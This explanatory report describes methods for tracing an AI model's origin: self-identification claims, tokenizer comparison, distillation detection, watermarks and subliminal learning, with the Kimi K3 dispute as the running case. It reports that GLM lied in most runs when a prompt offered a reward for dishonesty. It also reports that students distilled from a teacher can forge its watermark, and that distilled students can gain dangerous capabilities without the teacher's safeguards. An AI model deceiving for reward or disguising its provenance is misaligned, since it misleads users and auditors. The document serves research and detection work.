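Greenblatt also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets it continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Claude models don't describe themselves this way, so K3 must have learned the string from somewhere other than Claude's ordinary conversation, possibly from records of API requests, though the identifiers also appear in public code. A dated identifier is a better clue than the bare name because it is more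 specific.

He also observed that K3's statements about its values resembled Claude's, but its hidden reasoning read more like that of OpenAI's models. When that reasoning mentioned a company K3 should avoid naming as its creator, it was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT, a well-known embarrassment for developers of open models, and paid less attention to Claude. If so, K3 called itself Claude partly because Moonshot had neglected to suppress that name.

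The claims had stopped by 20 July, when the two researchers put the direct question to the same service again and K3 gave its name as Kimi all ten times. They repeated four of their tests, and none of the 40 answers named Claude. This is unlikely to be chance, because even at Greenblatt's lower rate, 40 answers would all avoid the name only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

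### Names that models will accept

The same researchers also used a single line in the system prompt to tell each model that it was a different model. They tried 38 pairings of a model with another model's name, and in 29 of them the model accepted the name at least 90% of the time. When told they were Kimi, all the models other than K3, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed in all ten runs. The models also changed their stated knowledge cutoffs to match the new identity, so a consistent story about a model's background doesn't make the name it gives more credible.

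K3 sometimes called itself Claude unprompted but, oddly, was one of the models more likely to reject an assigned name. When the prompt told it that it was Claude, it accepted the name in only five of ten runs. Training a model not to use one specific name might produce this behaviour, and would also explain why several models rejected the name ChatGPT.

Leading questions have a milder version of the same effect. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked models "Are you X?" for ten real models, excluding each model's own family, and for three invented ones, which gave a baseline for how readily a model says yes to any name. "Are you Qwen?" got the most agreement, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost no model agreed that it was Mistral or Llama. An investigator who asks only about the suspected teacher could easily mistake a general tendency to say yes for evidence of the model's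 origin.

Assigning a model a name can change much more than how it introduces itself. The two researchers asked GLM 5.2 about six subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It gave uncensored answers 17% of the time under its default identity and 85% of the time when told that it was Claude. This difference does not establish that GLM contains a hidden copy of Claude that the name switches on.

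The controls suggest that the name "Claude" works mainly as a hint that the developer is Western. When the prompt said only that the model came from a Western laboratory, 62% to 81% of GLM's answers were uncensored, compared with 27% when it placed the developer in Beijing. GLM's training data presumably contains both frank and official accounts of these subjects, and the prompt affects which kind it produces. The effect is far from universal, since Qwen's answers stayed entirely censored under every name and Kimi's service rejected most of the questions before they reached the model.

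The researchers reached a similar conclusion when they tested dishonesty with a prompt that offered the model a reward for lying. GLM gave a deceptive answer in 63% to 69% of runs with no system prompt, and in only 22% when told that it was Claude. But a prompt containing only the date reduced the rate to 43%, and any assistant identity, including GLM's own, reduced it to between 20% and 40%. Without those extra conditions, it would have looked as though GLM had inherited Claude's honesty.

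GLM sounded somewhat more like Claude under Claude's name. Its use of phrases like "I want to be direct with you" rose from 12% to 42% of answers, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests. But GLM also began writing "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers and used dashes in 93%, while the real Claude used "I appreciate" in 1% and dashes in none, so GLM seemed to caricature Claude's style rather than copy it. K3's style hardly changed when the researchers told it that it was Claude. The comparison is exploratory because the researchers chose these verbal habits by hand, but it shows that a model can take a rival's name without closely imitating the rival.

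### Picking up a name from style

Another group of researchers tested whether a model keeps its own name after being trained on the answers of another model, such as Claude, with every mention of that other model deleted. They took 1,000 everyday requests from a public collection, got answers from several well-known models, and filtered out anything that mentioned a model, a laboratory or AI identity. Then they fine-tuned various open models on the rest and asked each one 22 questions about who it was, sampling eight answers to each question.

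As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on human answers from the original collection. The base version of OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after this control training, compared with 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's filtered answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate of claims to be a GPT model from 45.5% in the control to 70.5%.

The proposed explanation is that OLMo had already learned from its pretraining data to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude, so fine-tuning it to write in that style also led it to use the name. Two further results support this. Among the nine base models tested, those with more recent pretraining data, which would have included more AI-generated text, generally showed stronger effects. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older and better-known models from their teacher's family. One Qwen model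 trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even when a name comes from a teacher, the version may be wrong.

To test style separately from content, the researchers also had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English, keeping the information, and trained three chat models on the result. In two of them, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so content seems to have mattered too for this model.

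These results undermine the argument that a competent copier would have replaced the name. A developer could remove "Claude" from every line of its training data and still get a model that calls itself Claude. But the results also make a model's claim to be Claude weaker evidence of distillation, because the developer might have got text in Claude's style from the open web, or even from human writers who had picked up its habits.

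The transfer isn't reliable in either direction. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo. Models that had already been through a developer's full fine-tuning varied a lot, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed. Strong shifts towards Claude appeared only in some Chinese chat models. The researchers don't conclude that those models had already been trained on more of Claude's output, because weaker identity training could produce the same result. They ran each experiment only once.

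Training a model on another model's answers can change the name it gives without changing its opinions. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the control. The researchers then asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as "complex and contested". Qwen's earlier training on these topics evidently survived, which suggests that investigators who suspect a model is using a borrowed name should look for traits that are harder to change.

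### What an identity claim can support

One wrong name in a model's output is almost no evidence of who made the model, because most models will eventually produce one. The claim deserves more attention if it appears often, in several languages and wordings, with no hidden system prompt, and if comparable models don't produce it. Even then, it mainly suggests that the training material contained a lot of text by or about the named model. That text could have come from deliberate distillation, the open web or a forger, and the name alone isn't enough to determine which.

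A correct name is no more informative. According to ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a set of measurements from a company that sells access to models, K3's successor Kimi K3.1 Pro identifies itself correctly 100% of the time. This shows that Moonshot has taught the model its name or put it in a prompt, but it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro learned from Claude. ZenMux also reports that inclusionAI's models mostly avoid the question, giving no usable identity in about 70% of their answers. The next-highest figure for any developer was 14%, for MiniMax.

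Identity claims may be most useful as a reason to run better tests, but they can disappear. If the two researchers had started on 20 July, they would have found no sign that K3 had ever called itself Claude. An investigator should therefore save the full answers with the date, the exact wording and the provider. The provider matters because *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own. A model's answers could change because of the company hosting it, or a switch between hosts, without any decision by the developer.

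A change that can be traced to the developer shows that the developer noticed the model's claim, could alter it within days and wanted it to stop. A company that had distilled Claude and one that was merely embarrassed by a bug would both want to fix the claim, so the change doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. It is weak evidence against a false flag, because a developer that had planted a rival's name to mislead people would have more reason to leave it in place.

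## Borrowed tokenizers, chat templates and file formats

A developer can train a model with another developer's tokenizer, because the tokenizer is chosen before training starts and many of the best-known ones are free to download. A matching tokenizer therefore doesn't prove who made a model. It is still harder to fake after training than the name a model gives itself, which one line in a system prompt can change, because the model has learned what each token means.

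### How a tokenizer comes about

Most language models use tokenizers built with byte-pair encoding. The developer collects a sample of text, splits it into words, and breaks each word into bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one letter). A program counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most common pair into a new token, and adds this "merge" to a list. It repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the same order.

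Suppose the sample contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" four times. The pair h+e occurs 11 times, t+h seven times and e+n six times, so the first merge makes "he". Now t+he occurs seven times and he+n six times, so the second merge makes "the". After that, he+n occurs four times, in "hen", and the+n occurs twice, in "then", so the program makes "hen" third and "then" last.

If the sample came from a poultry magazine, "hen" might appear ten times. The first merge would still make "he", but he+n would now occur 12 times, so "hen" would come before "the". The program would also build "then" from t+hen instead of the+n. Both samples produce the same vocabulary but different merge lists, which is why *Train It and Forget It* (2025) describes the list as containing strictly more information than the vocabulary.

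A commercial tokenizer may have a list of 100,000 merges or more. Two developers working independently would almost never produce the same list, because small differences in their training text would change the order, so if two long lists are identical, one developer almost certainly copied the other or both copied a third. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 contains the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, followed by 27,744 new ones. Meta got most of its tokenizer from OpenAI, but that doesn't make Llama 3 an OpenAI model.

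### Why a match is weak evidence

Companies publish tokenizers because they charge by the token and want customers to be able to check the count, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025). In its model card for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, OpenAI describes releasing a tokenizer that includes the special tokens for its chat format.

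Adopting a published tokenizer saves work and makes a model compatible with others. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Neto, 2025) gives the example of speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The technique is much simpler if both models have the same vocabulary.

Reuse is common. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) compared 33 released tokenizers and found that nine gave exactly the same results as another on every sentence tested, in five languages. Some matches were within one company, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, but Microsoft's Phi-4, the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 and IBM's Granite-4.1 all matched cl100k, the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An anonymous model that splits text like cl100k could therefore come from at least four organisations,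 even if nobody is trying to disguise its origin.

A match with an unpublished tokenizer would be more informative, since fewer people could have copied it, but outsiders can still learn something about one. *TokEval* (2026) approximates the rule Claude uses to split text before merging, using token counts from Anthropic's API. The researchers don't know how close their approximation is to the real rule.

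### Counting tokens from outside

Matching token counts were an early clue to who made Ox Alpha. Xi (2026) tested this clue systematically in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, three days before Zhipu acknowledged the model. Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to known models, then calculated the difference between Ox Alpha's reported token count and each known model's. If two services use the same tokenizer, this difference should be the same for every text, because it comes only from the lengths of their hidden instructions.

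Ox Alpha's token count was 75 higher than GLM-5.3's, a Zhipu model, on every text in the main test. On short questions alone, three unrelated models, including Kimi K3, also appeared to match, but their differences from Ox Alpha varied on longer texts, in one case from 69 to 77 tokens. GLM-5.2 matched as well as GLM-5.3 did, so the tokenizer identified Zhipu's model family but not the version.

Xi also simulated a service that ran a Kimi model but falsified its token counts to match GLM's. The tokenizer test identified the model as GLM, but Xi's procedure still flagged the service because the model called itself Kimi when asked. An operator who can falsify token counts can presumably also control what the model calls itself, so this safeguard is fragile.

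### Changing the tokenizer of a finished model

Researchers can replace a model's tokenizer after training, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. Goddard and Neto gave Llama 3's tokenizer to Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, without further training. Its score fell from 64.5% to 62.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 55.9% to 14.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

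Goddard and Neto suspected that the problem was how the tokenizers split numbers. Mistral NeMo uses one token per digit, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits in a token. To test this, they gave Mistral NeMo's tokenizer to a Qwen model that also uses one token per digit. Its GSM8K score fell much less, from 82.6% to 78.0%. An unexplained weakness in arithmetic could therefore be a sign of a replaced tokenizer, but a replacement that splits numbers in a similar way might leave no such sign.

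Further training can also repair some of the damage. Training a small Llama model on two billion more tokens reduced the penalty on a measure of text prediction from 8.4% to 1.9%. Larger changes may need much more training. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing a tokenizer required extensive further pretraining, which Chaudhary puts at about 50 billion tokens. That is a lot for a small laboratory, but not much compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining run.

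People also replace tokenizers for ordinary reasons. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) replaced the 151,000-token tokenizer of three Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token Portuguese one. The adapted models kept much of their ability on harder tests but did worse on some easier ones. Someone who compared only the tokenizers could easily miss that these models descend from Qwen3. A tokenizer comparison alone therefore can't prove or rule out descent.

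### What a merge list says about its source text

A borrowed tokenizer still carries traces of the text its original maker trained it on. Hayase and colleagues showed how to recover the mixture of languages, code and other material in that text. Training builds the tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most common pair of tokens, so each merge limits what the mixture could have been.

Suppose one pair of tokens occurs twice per thousand pairs in English and ten times per thousand in code, while another occurs eight times in English and four times in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, code must have made up at least half the sample. The researchers combined a great many of these constraints and calculated the mixture that fitted them best.

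"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that the training text for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, while about 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's was code. In controlled tests with ten languages, the typical error was only about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.7 points when the tokenizers were trained on web pages but Wikipedia was used to estimate how common each pair of tokens was. An investigator rarely has text from the original source, so the larger error is probably more realistic.

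Rare tokens can reveal more specific sources, because an obscure string gets into the vocabulary only if the sample repeats it often enough, while a common word would get into almost any vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several strange Swiss German tokens in the StarCoder2 tokenizer to a single file of solutions to a Wordle game. If only one company had such a file, its tokens would be a good clue to who made the tokenizer. But anyone who copied the tokenizer would also copy those tokens, so they would be little evidence of who trained the model.

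Tong and colleagues tried to determine systematically whether a particular dataset was used to train a tokenizer. Their best method scored 0.771 against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on this method by focusing on rare tokens. They also tested several ways of hiding the evidence, such as removing rare tokens or randomising the merge order, but none hid it completely in vocabularies of commercial size. These methods are useful for checking whether a tokenizer was trained on a suspected dataset, but they aren't accurate enough to identify its maker on their own.

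### Tokens the model never learned

The model's weights separately reflect how often each token appeared in the training data. They include a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts these rows. If a token hardly ever appears, its embedding tends to stay near its starting value or shrink towards zero, and the model may respond to the token with nonsense.

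Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to pick the 2% of tokens that looked least trained. They asked the model to repeat each one, and counted a token as under-trained if the model assigned it a probability below 1%. On OLMo v1.7, an open model whose training data they could check, the embeddings were closely related to how often each token appeared in that data.

This makes it possible to compare the text behind a tokenizer with the text behind a model. If the tokenizer's maker evidently used a lot of some kind of text and the model barely knows the resulting tokens, the tokenizer may have come from somewhere else. Land and Bartolo's results include several models that share tokenizers:

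| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 of 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 of 5,117 |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained both the GPT-NeoX model and its tokenizer on a dataset called the Pile. Only 10 of the tokens tested in that model were under-trained. OLMo, from the Allen Institute, uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 of its tested tokens were under-trained. If OLMo had appeared anonymously, an investigator who saw the tokenizer might have credited the model to EleutherAI, although the mismatch between the tokenizer and the training data would have been a good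 reason to doubt that.

The 178 tokens would not have shown why the real developer chose the tokenizer. The Allen Institute was reusing a convenient public file, but a developer who wanted to frame EleutherAI could have taken the same file, trained on the same data as OLMo and ended up with the same tokens. Only evidence from outside the model could distinguish these cases.

A moderate mismatch is not even good evidence of borrowing, as the Gemma models show. Google made both models and their tokenizer, yet the smaller model has about four times as many under-trained tokens as the larger one. The difference between GPT-J and GPT-2 Medium is about as large. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also mishandled some tokens from OpenAI's own tokenizer. A developer may train its tokenizer on a different sample of text from its model, as Meta seems to have done with the first Llama. Hayase and colleagues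 estimated that books made up about 23% of the tokenizer's training text, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model.

### How well the mismatch test works now

Recent research suggests that whether embeddings can reveal unused tokens depends partly on how a model stores them. Some models use a single embedding table to read and predict tokens, so each training step adjusts every row and the embeddings of unused tokens keep a normal size. Others use separate tables, and weight decay, a training setting that gradually shrinks weights, can reduce an unused token's input embedding almost to zero.

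*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 291 open repositories. It reports near-zero embeddings in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables, and in none of the 101 with a single table. The simplest test, looking for near-zero embeddings, would therefore find nothing in most of these models. Finding nothing could mean that the developer used a well-matched tokenizer, but it could equally mean that they used a single table or turned off weight decay for embeddings. For single-table models, Land and Bartolo instead compare each token with tokens known to be unused, which an investigator has to pick by hand.

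Near-zero embeddings can be very informative when they appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues found 251 tokens with such embeddings in the model OLMoE, and none of those tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of its training data. Fine-tuned models inherit these embeddings, which are therefore evidence about whoever pretrained the base model. A commenter on *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis of OpenAI's open models, warned that many other factors also affect the size of an embedding.

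A cruder version of the test works without access to the weights. Land and Bartolo asked one of Mistral's closed models to repeat strings that Llama 2 models had barely been trained on, and it couldn't. This fitted other signs that the model might derive from Llama 2, including the leak of an early version as Miqu. But an unrelated model that used Llama 2's tokenizer could fail in the same way.

Shared vocabularies can distort other comparisons too, because two models that choose from the same tokens will agree more often by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) corrects for this when it compares models' likely next tokens on 250 questions, and it doesn't claim that such evidence can establish a model's exact origin. The mismatch test is also limited. Embeddings can reveal which tokens a model rarely saw, but the research doesn't provide an error rate for deciding whether a developer borrowed its tokenizer.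 A mismatch as large as OLMo's is good evidence of different training data, but a small one could have many causes.

### Labels that anyone can edit

Chat templates and configuration files are even weaker evidence, because anyone can edit them. The same goes for tensor names, which are labels for blocks of weights that anyone can change without altering the weights themselves.

Such labels can easily cause confusion, as they did with Yi-34B, a model the Chinese company 01.AI released in November 2023. A Hugging Face user called ehartford pointed out that it had the structure of Meta's Llama, with two tensors renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the usual names. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*, the company said it had renamed parts of the code for experiments and forgotten to change them back. It denied trying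 to hide where the design came from.

The user chargoddard published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy of Yi with Llama's tensor names, which made the model look more like Llama without any retraining. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked about Yi's status, and 01.AI replied that "LlamaForCausalLM" in its configuration file referred to the architecture and didn't mean that Yi derived from Llama. EleutherAI defended the company, arguing that reusing a published architecture was normal and that language models differ mainly because of their training data. Checking whether Yi contained any of Llama's training would have required comparing the two models' weights.

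A special token is better evidence when the model produces it unprompted. Land and Bartolo noticed that Mistral's "large" model occasionally produced a marker for calling software tools, and the same marker later appeared in the tokenizer of another Mistral model. Adding a new chat template to a model's files wouldn't make the model produce such a marker unprompted, although deliberate fine-tuning could.

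## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can make its model sound like a rival's by training it on the rival's answers, and many developers do so without meaning to deceive anyone. The rival's model is then called the teacher and the new model the student. A different developer chose the student's design, gathered its data, paid for the computation and ran the training. An investigator who finds a teacher's traces in a model has therefore learned something about its training data, but still has to find out who trained it.

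### What a student learns

Distillation adjusts the student's weights so that the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answers. Those answers are all the student gets from the teacher, and they contain only part of the teacher's knowledge. The student therefore tends to pick up the teacher's style, its way of working through problems and some of its mistakes, but much less of its knowledge.

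The effects of distillation can still go beyond the topics in the data. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a leading model (the teacher) can help a student model acquire dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology, even when few of the teacher's answers are about those fields. The teacher's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to the student.

A student model's reasoning also keeps some habits from before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each sentence of a distilled model's reasoning was for the teacher and for the original student. Some sentences come mainly from the teacher and some mainly from the original student. Others were already likely for both, so their resemblance to the teacher's output may not be due to distillation.

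A student model's grammar seems to identify its teacher better than its vocabulary does. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify teachers from their students' summaries and answers. Shared phrases were unreliable clues, but the students copied their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a preposition.

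### Telling models apart by style

Undisguised models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Much of the difference is in word choice, since a classifier trained on answers with their words shuffled still scored 88.9%. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the answers or translate them into Chinese, classifiers trained on the altered text scored over 91%. Summarizing the answers reduced this to 58.1%. So light rewriting doesn't remove a model's style, but an investigator may need examples rewritten the same way to recognize it.

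In distillation experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model's style revealed the source of its fine-tuning data much better than the source of its base model. They fine-tuned a base model from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, the first on Llama's answers and the second on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

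The researchers also left one model out of the classifier's training to see which of the others it resembled. The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. This might reflect ChatGPT text in Grok's training data, but the classifier had to choose from a list that didn't include Grok. It also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text. ChatGPT can't have learned its style from Phi-4, which was developed later. A resemblance doesn't show which model influenced the other, or whether both learned from a third.

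### Identifying the teacher

A better method is to measure how training changed the suspected student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each version predicts them by its average loss per token, where lower is better. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers show the largest drop in loss from the earlier version to the newer one.

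Suppose a model's loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while its loss on teacher B's fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A is the better candidate, because the loss fell by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's. An investigator who looked only at the newer version would pick B because its answers are easier to predict, but they were also easier to predict for the older version.

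This method identified the correct teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. With ten candidates to choose from, it was also right for all seven publicly released models they tested that were known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. The signal appeared after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, so a positive result gives very little indication of how much the student learned from its teacher.

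It's harder to tell whether any of the candidates taught a model at all. The researchers set a threshold using models whose teachers they knew. When the suspect's teacher was among those used to set the threshold, they classified 92.9% of the real-world cases correctly. In controlled experiments with teachers that hadn't been used to set the threshold, accuracy was 60.5%. When the real teacher was removed from the candidates in these experiments, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

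The method also needs the suspect's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version. It failed completely on DeepSeek-R1's students when the researchers had R1's final answers without its reasoning. They didn't test students with several teachers, or data that one model wrote and another rewrote.

The researchers also found that the closest matches to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models were two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. An investigator who had found gpt-oss without a label could easily have credited it to a Chinese laboratory. The match does not establish that OpenAI copied the Chinese models, because the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was the very old GPT-2 XL, and DeepSeek-R1 itself showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1, including a tendency to use unusual Unicode characters. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI,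 treat all of these findings as preliminary.

### Radioactive watermarks

A teacher's developer can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking the teacher's answers. If the watermark makes the teacher favour certain tokens, a student trained on the answers learns to favour them slightly too. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call such text "radioactive" because it contaminates models trained on it. The holder of the watermark's key can then test a suspected student for the same preference.

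The test can detect training on watermarked text even when the student has seen little of it. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the test can give a p-value below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text is watermarked. A model that hadn't trained on watermarked text would produce a signal that strong less than once in 100,000 tests. Sander and colleagues found that without a watermark, training on another model's text is difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions.

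A positive test shows that the suspect's training data contained the teacher's text. It can't show whether the developer queried the teacher, bought the text or found it online, or whether the developer wanted the trace to be there. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), student models learned to produce their teacher's watermark in their own writing. The paper warns that someone could use such a student to write damaging text that appears to come from the teacher. The ability faded when the students were trained further on normal text, so a missing watermark doesn't rule out distillation.

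### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass between models through data that has no apparent connection with them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment with which Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect in 2025. A teacher model is told to love cats, then continues sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard everything except the numbers and train a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes responds enthusiastically that it likes cats best.

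This works best when the two models started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes the numbers it writes, in a way that depends on accidental details of its weights. A student with the same details has the same hidden link between cats and those numbers, so training on the numbers also strengthens its own preference for cats. In an unrelated model, the same numbers needn't have any connection with cats.

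Several experiments have compared related and unrelated students:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A student from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between Qwen and OLMo models, in both directions, and found no transfer.
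- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was very good at counting letters. Training on its answers to ordinary requests raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

But shared weights aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs between copies of the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of less than one point. But the largest increase between such models was 61 points, so a single strong result doesn't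 prove that two models are related.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in a small model. Changing the system prompt can also hide the effect. One student model in Nief and colleagues' study mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt it had trained on, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

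These results suggest a way to tell a relative from an imitator. An investigator could give the suspected parent an odd preference, collect number sequences from it and train the suspect on them. A strong shift toward that preference across many trials would point to shared starting weights, which an imitator wouldn't have. The investigator would need the suspect's weights but not the parent's, so the test might work even when the parent is a closed model such as Claude. But nobody designed these experiments as a test of ancestry, and a negative result would prove little because transfer sometimes failed between close relatives. The data must also be meaningless to people, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which ordinary prose carried traits between model families.

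### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that unsympathetic commentators pointed to accusations over Anthropic's own data collection, including a case about scraping content from Reddit. Those accusations may make the complaint hypocritical, but they don't affect whether the count is right.

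Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July. The Information reported that it topped a leading coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable's outputs, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

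Chinese officials had objected to such charges even before this one. Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, reported that on 18 July an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, called the fuss about distillation wrong and counterproductive. After Kratsios's statement, the commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In September, US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of distillation. The ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Even if the technique is common, a particular company may still have used fraudulent accounts to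 get the data.

Anthropic published much larger counts on 10 September:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
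| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These figures come from account and traffic records. They are good evidence that someone collected Claude's answers in bulk, but somewhat weaker evidence of who did it, since several companies may use the same network of resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The records also don't show how much of the text Moonshot used to train K3. Anthropic says Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models, but only Moonshot's own records could show which data it used to train each model.

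The September disclosure supports a slightly different charge against Moonshot from the one Kratsios made. Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, those answers may well have come from Opus.

This also weakens Moonshot's best-known defence. Shen quotes an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic's announcement dates Fable 5's general release to 9 June, although Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) notes that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on it. Xian is right that nobody could have pretrained K3 on Fable's answers in that time, but fine-tuning is much faster, and the dates don't rule out distilling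 an older Claude model.

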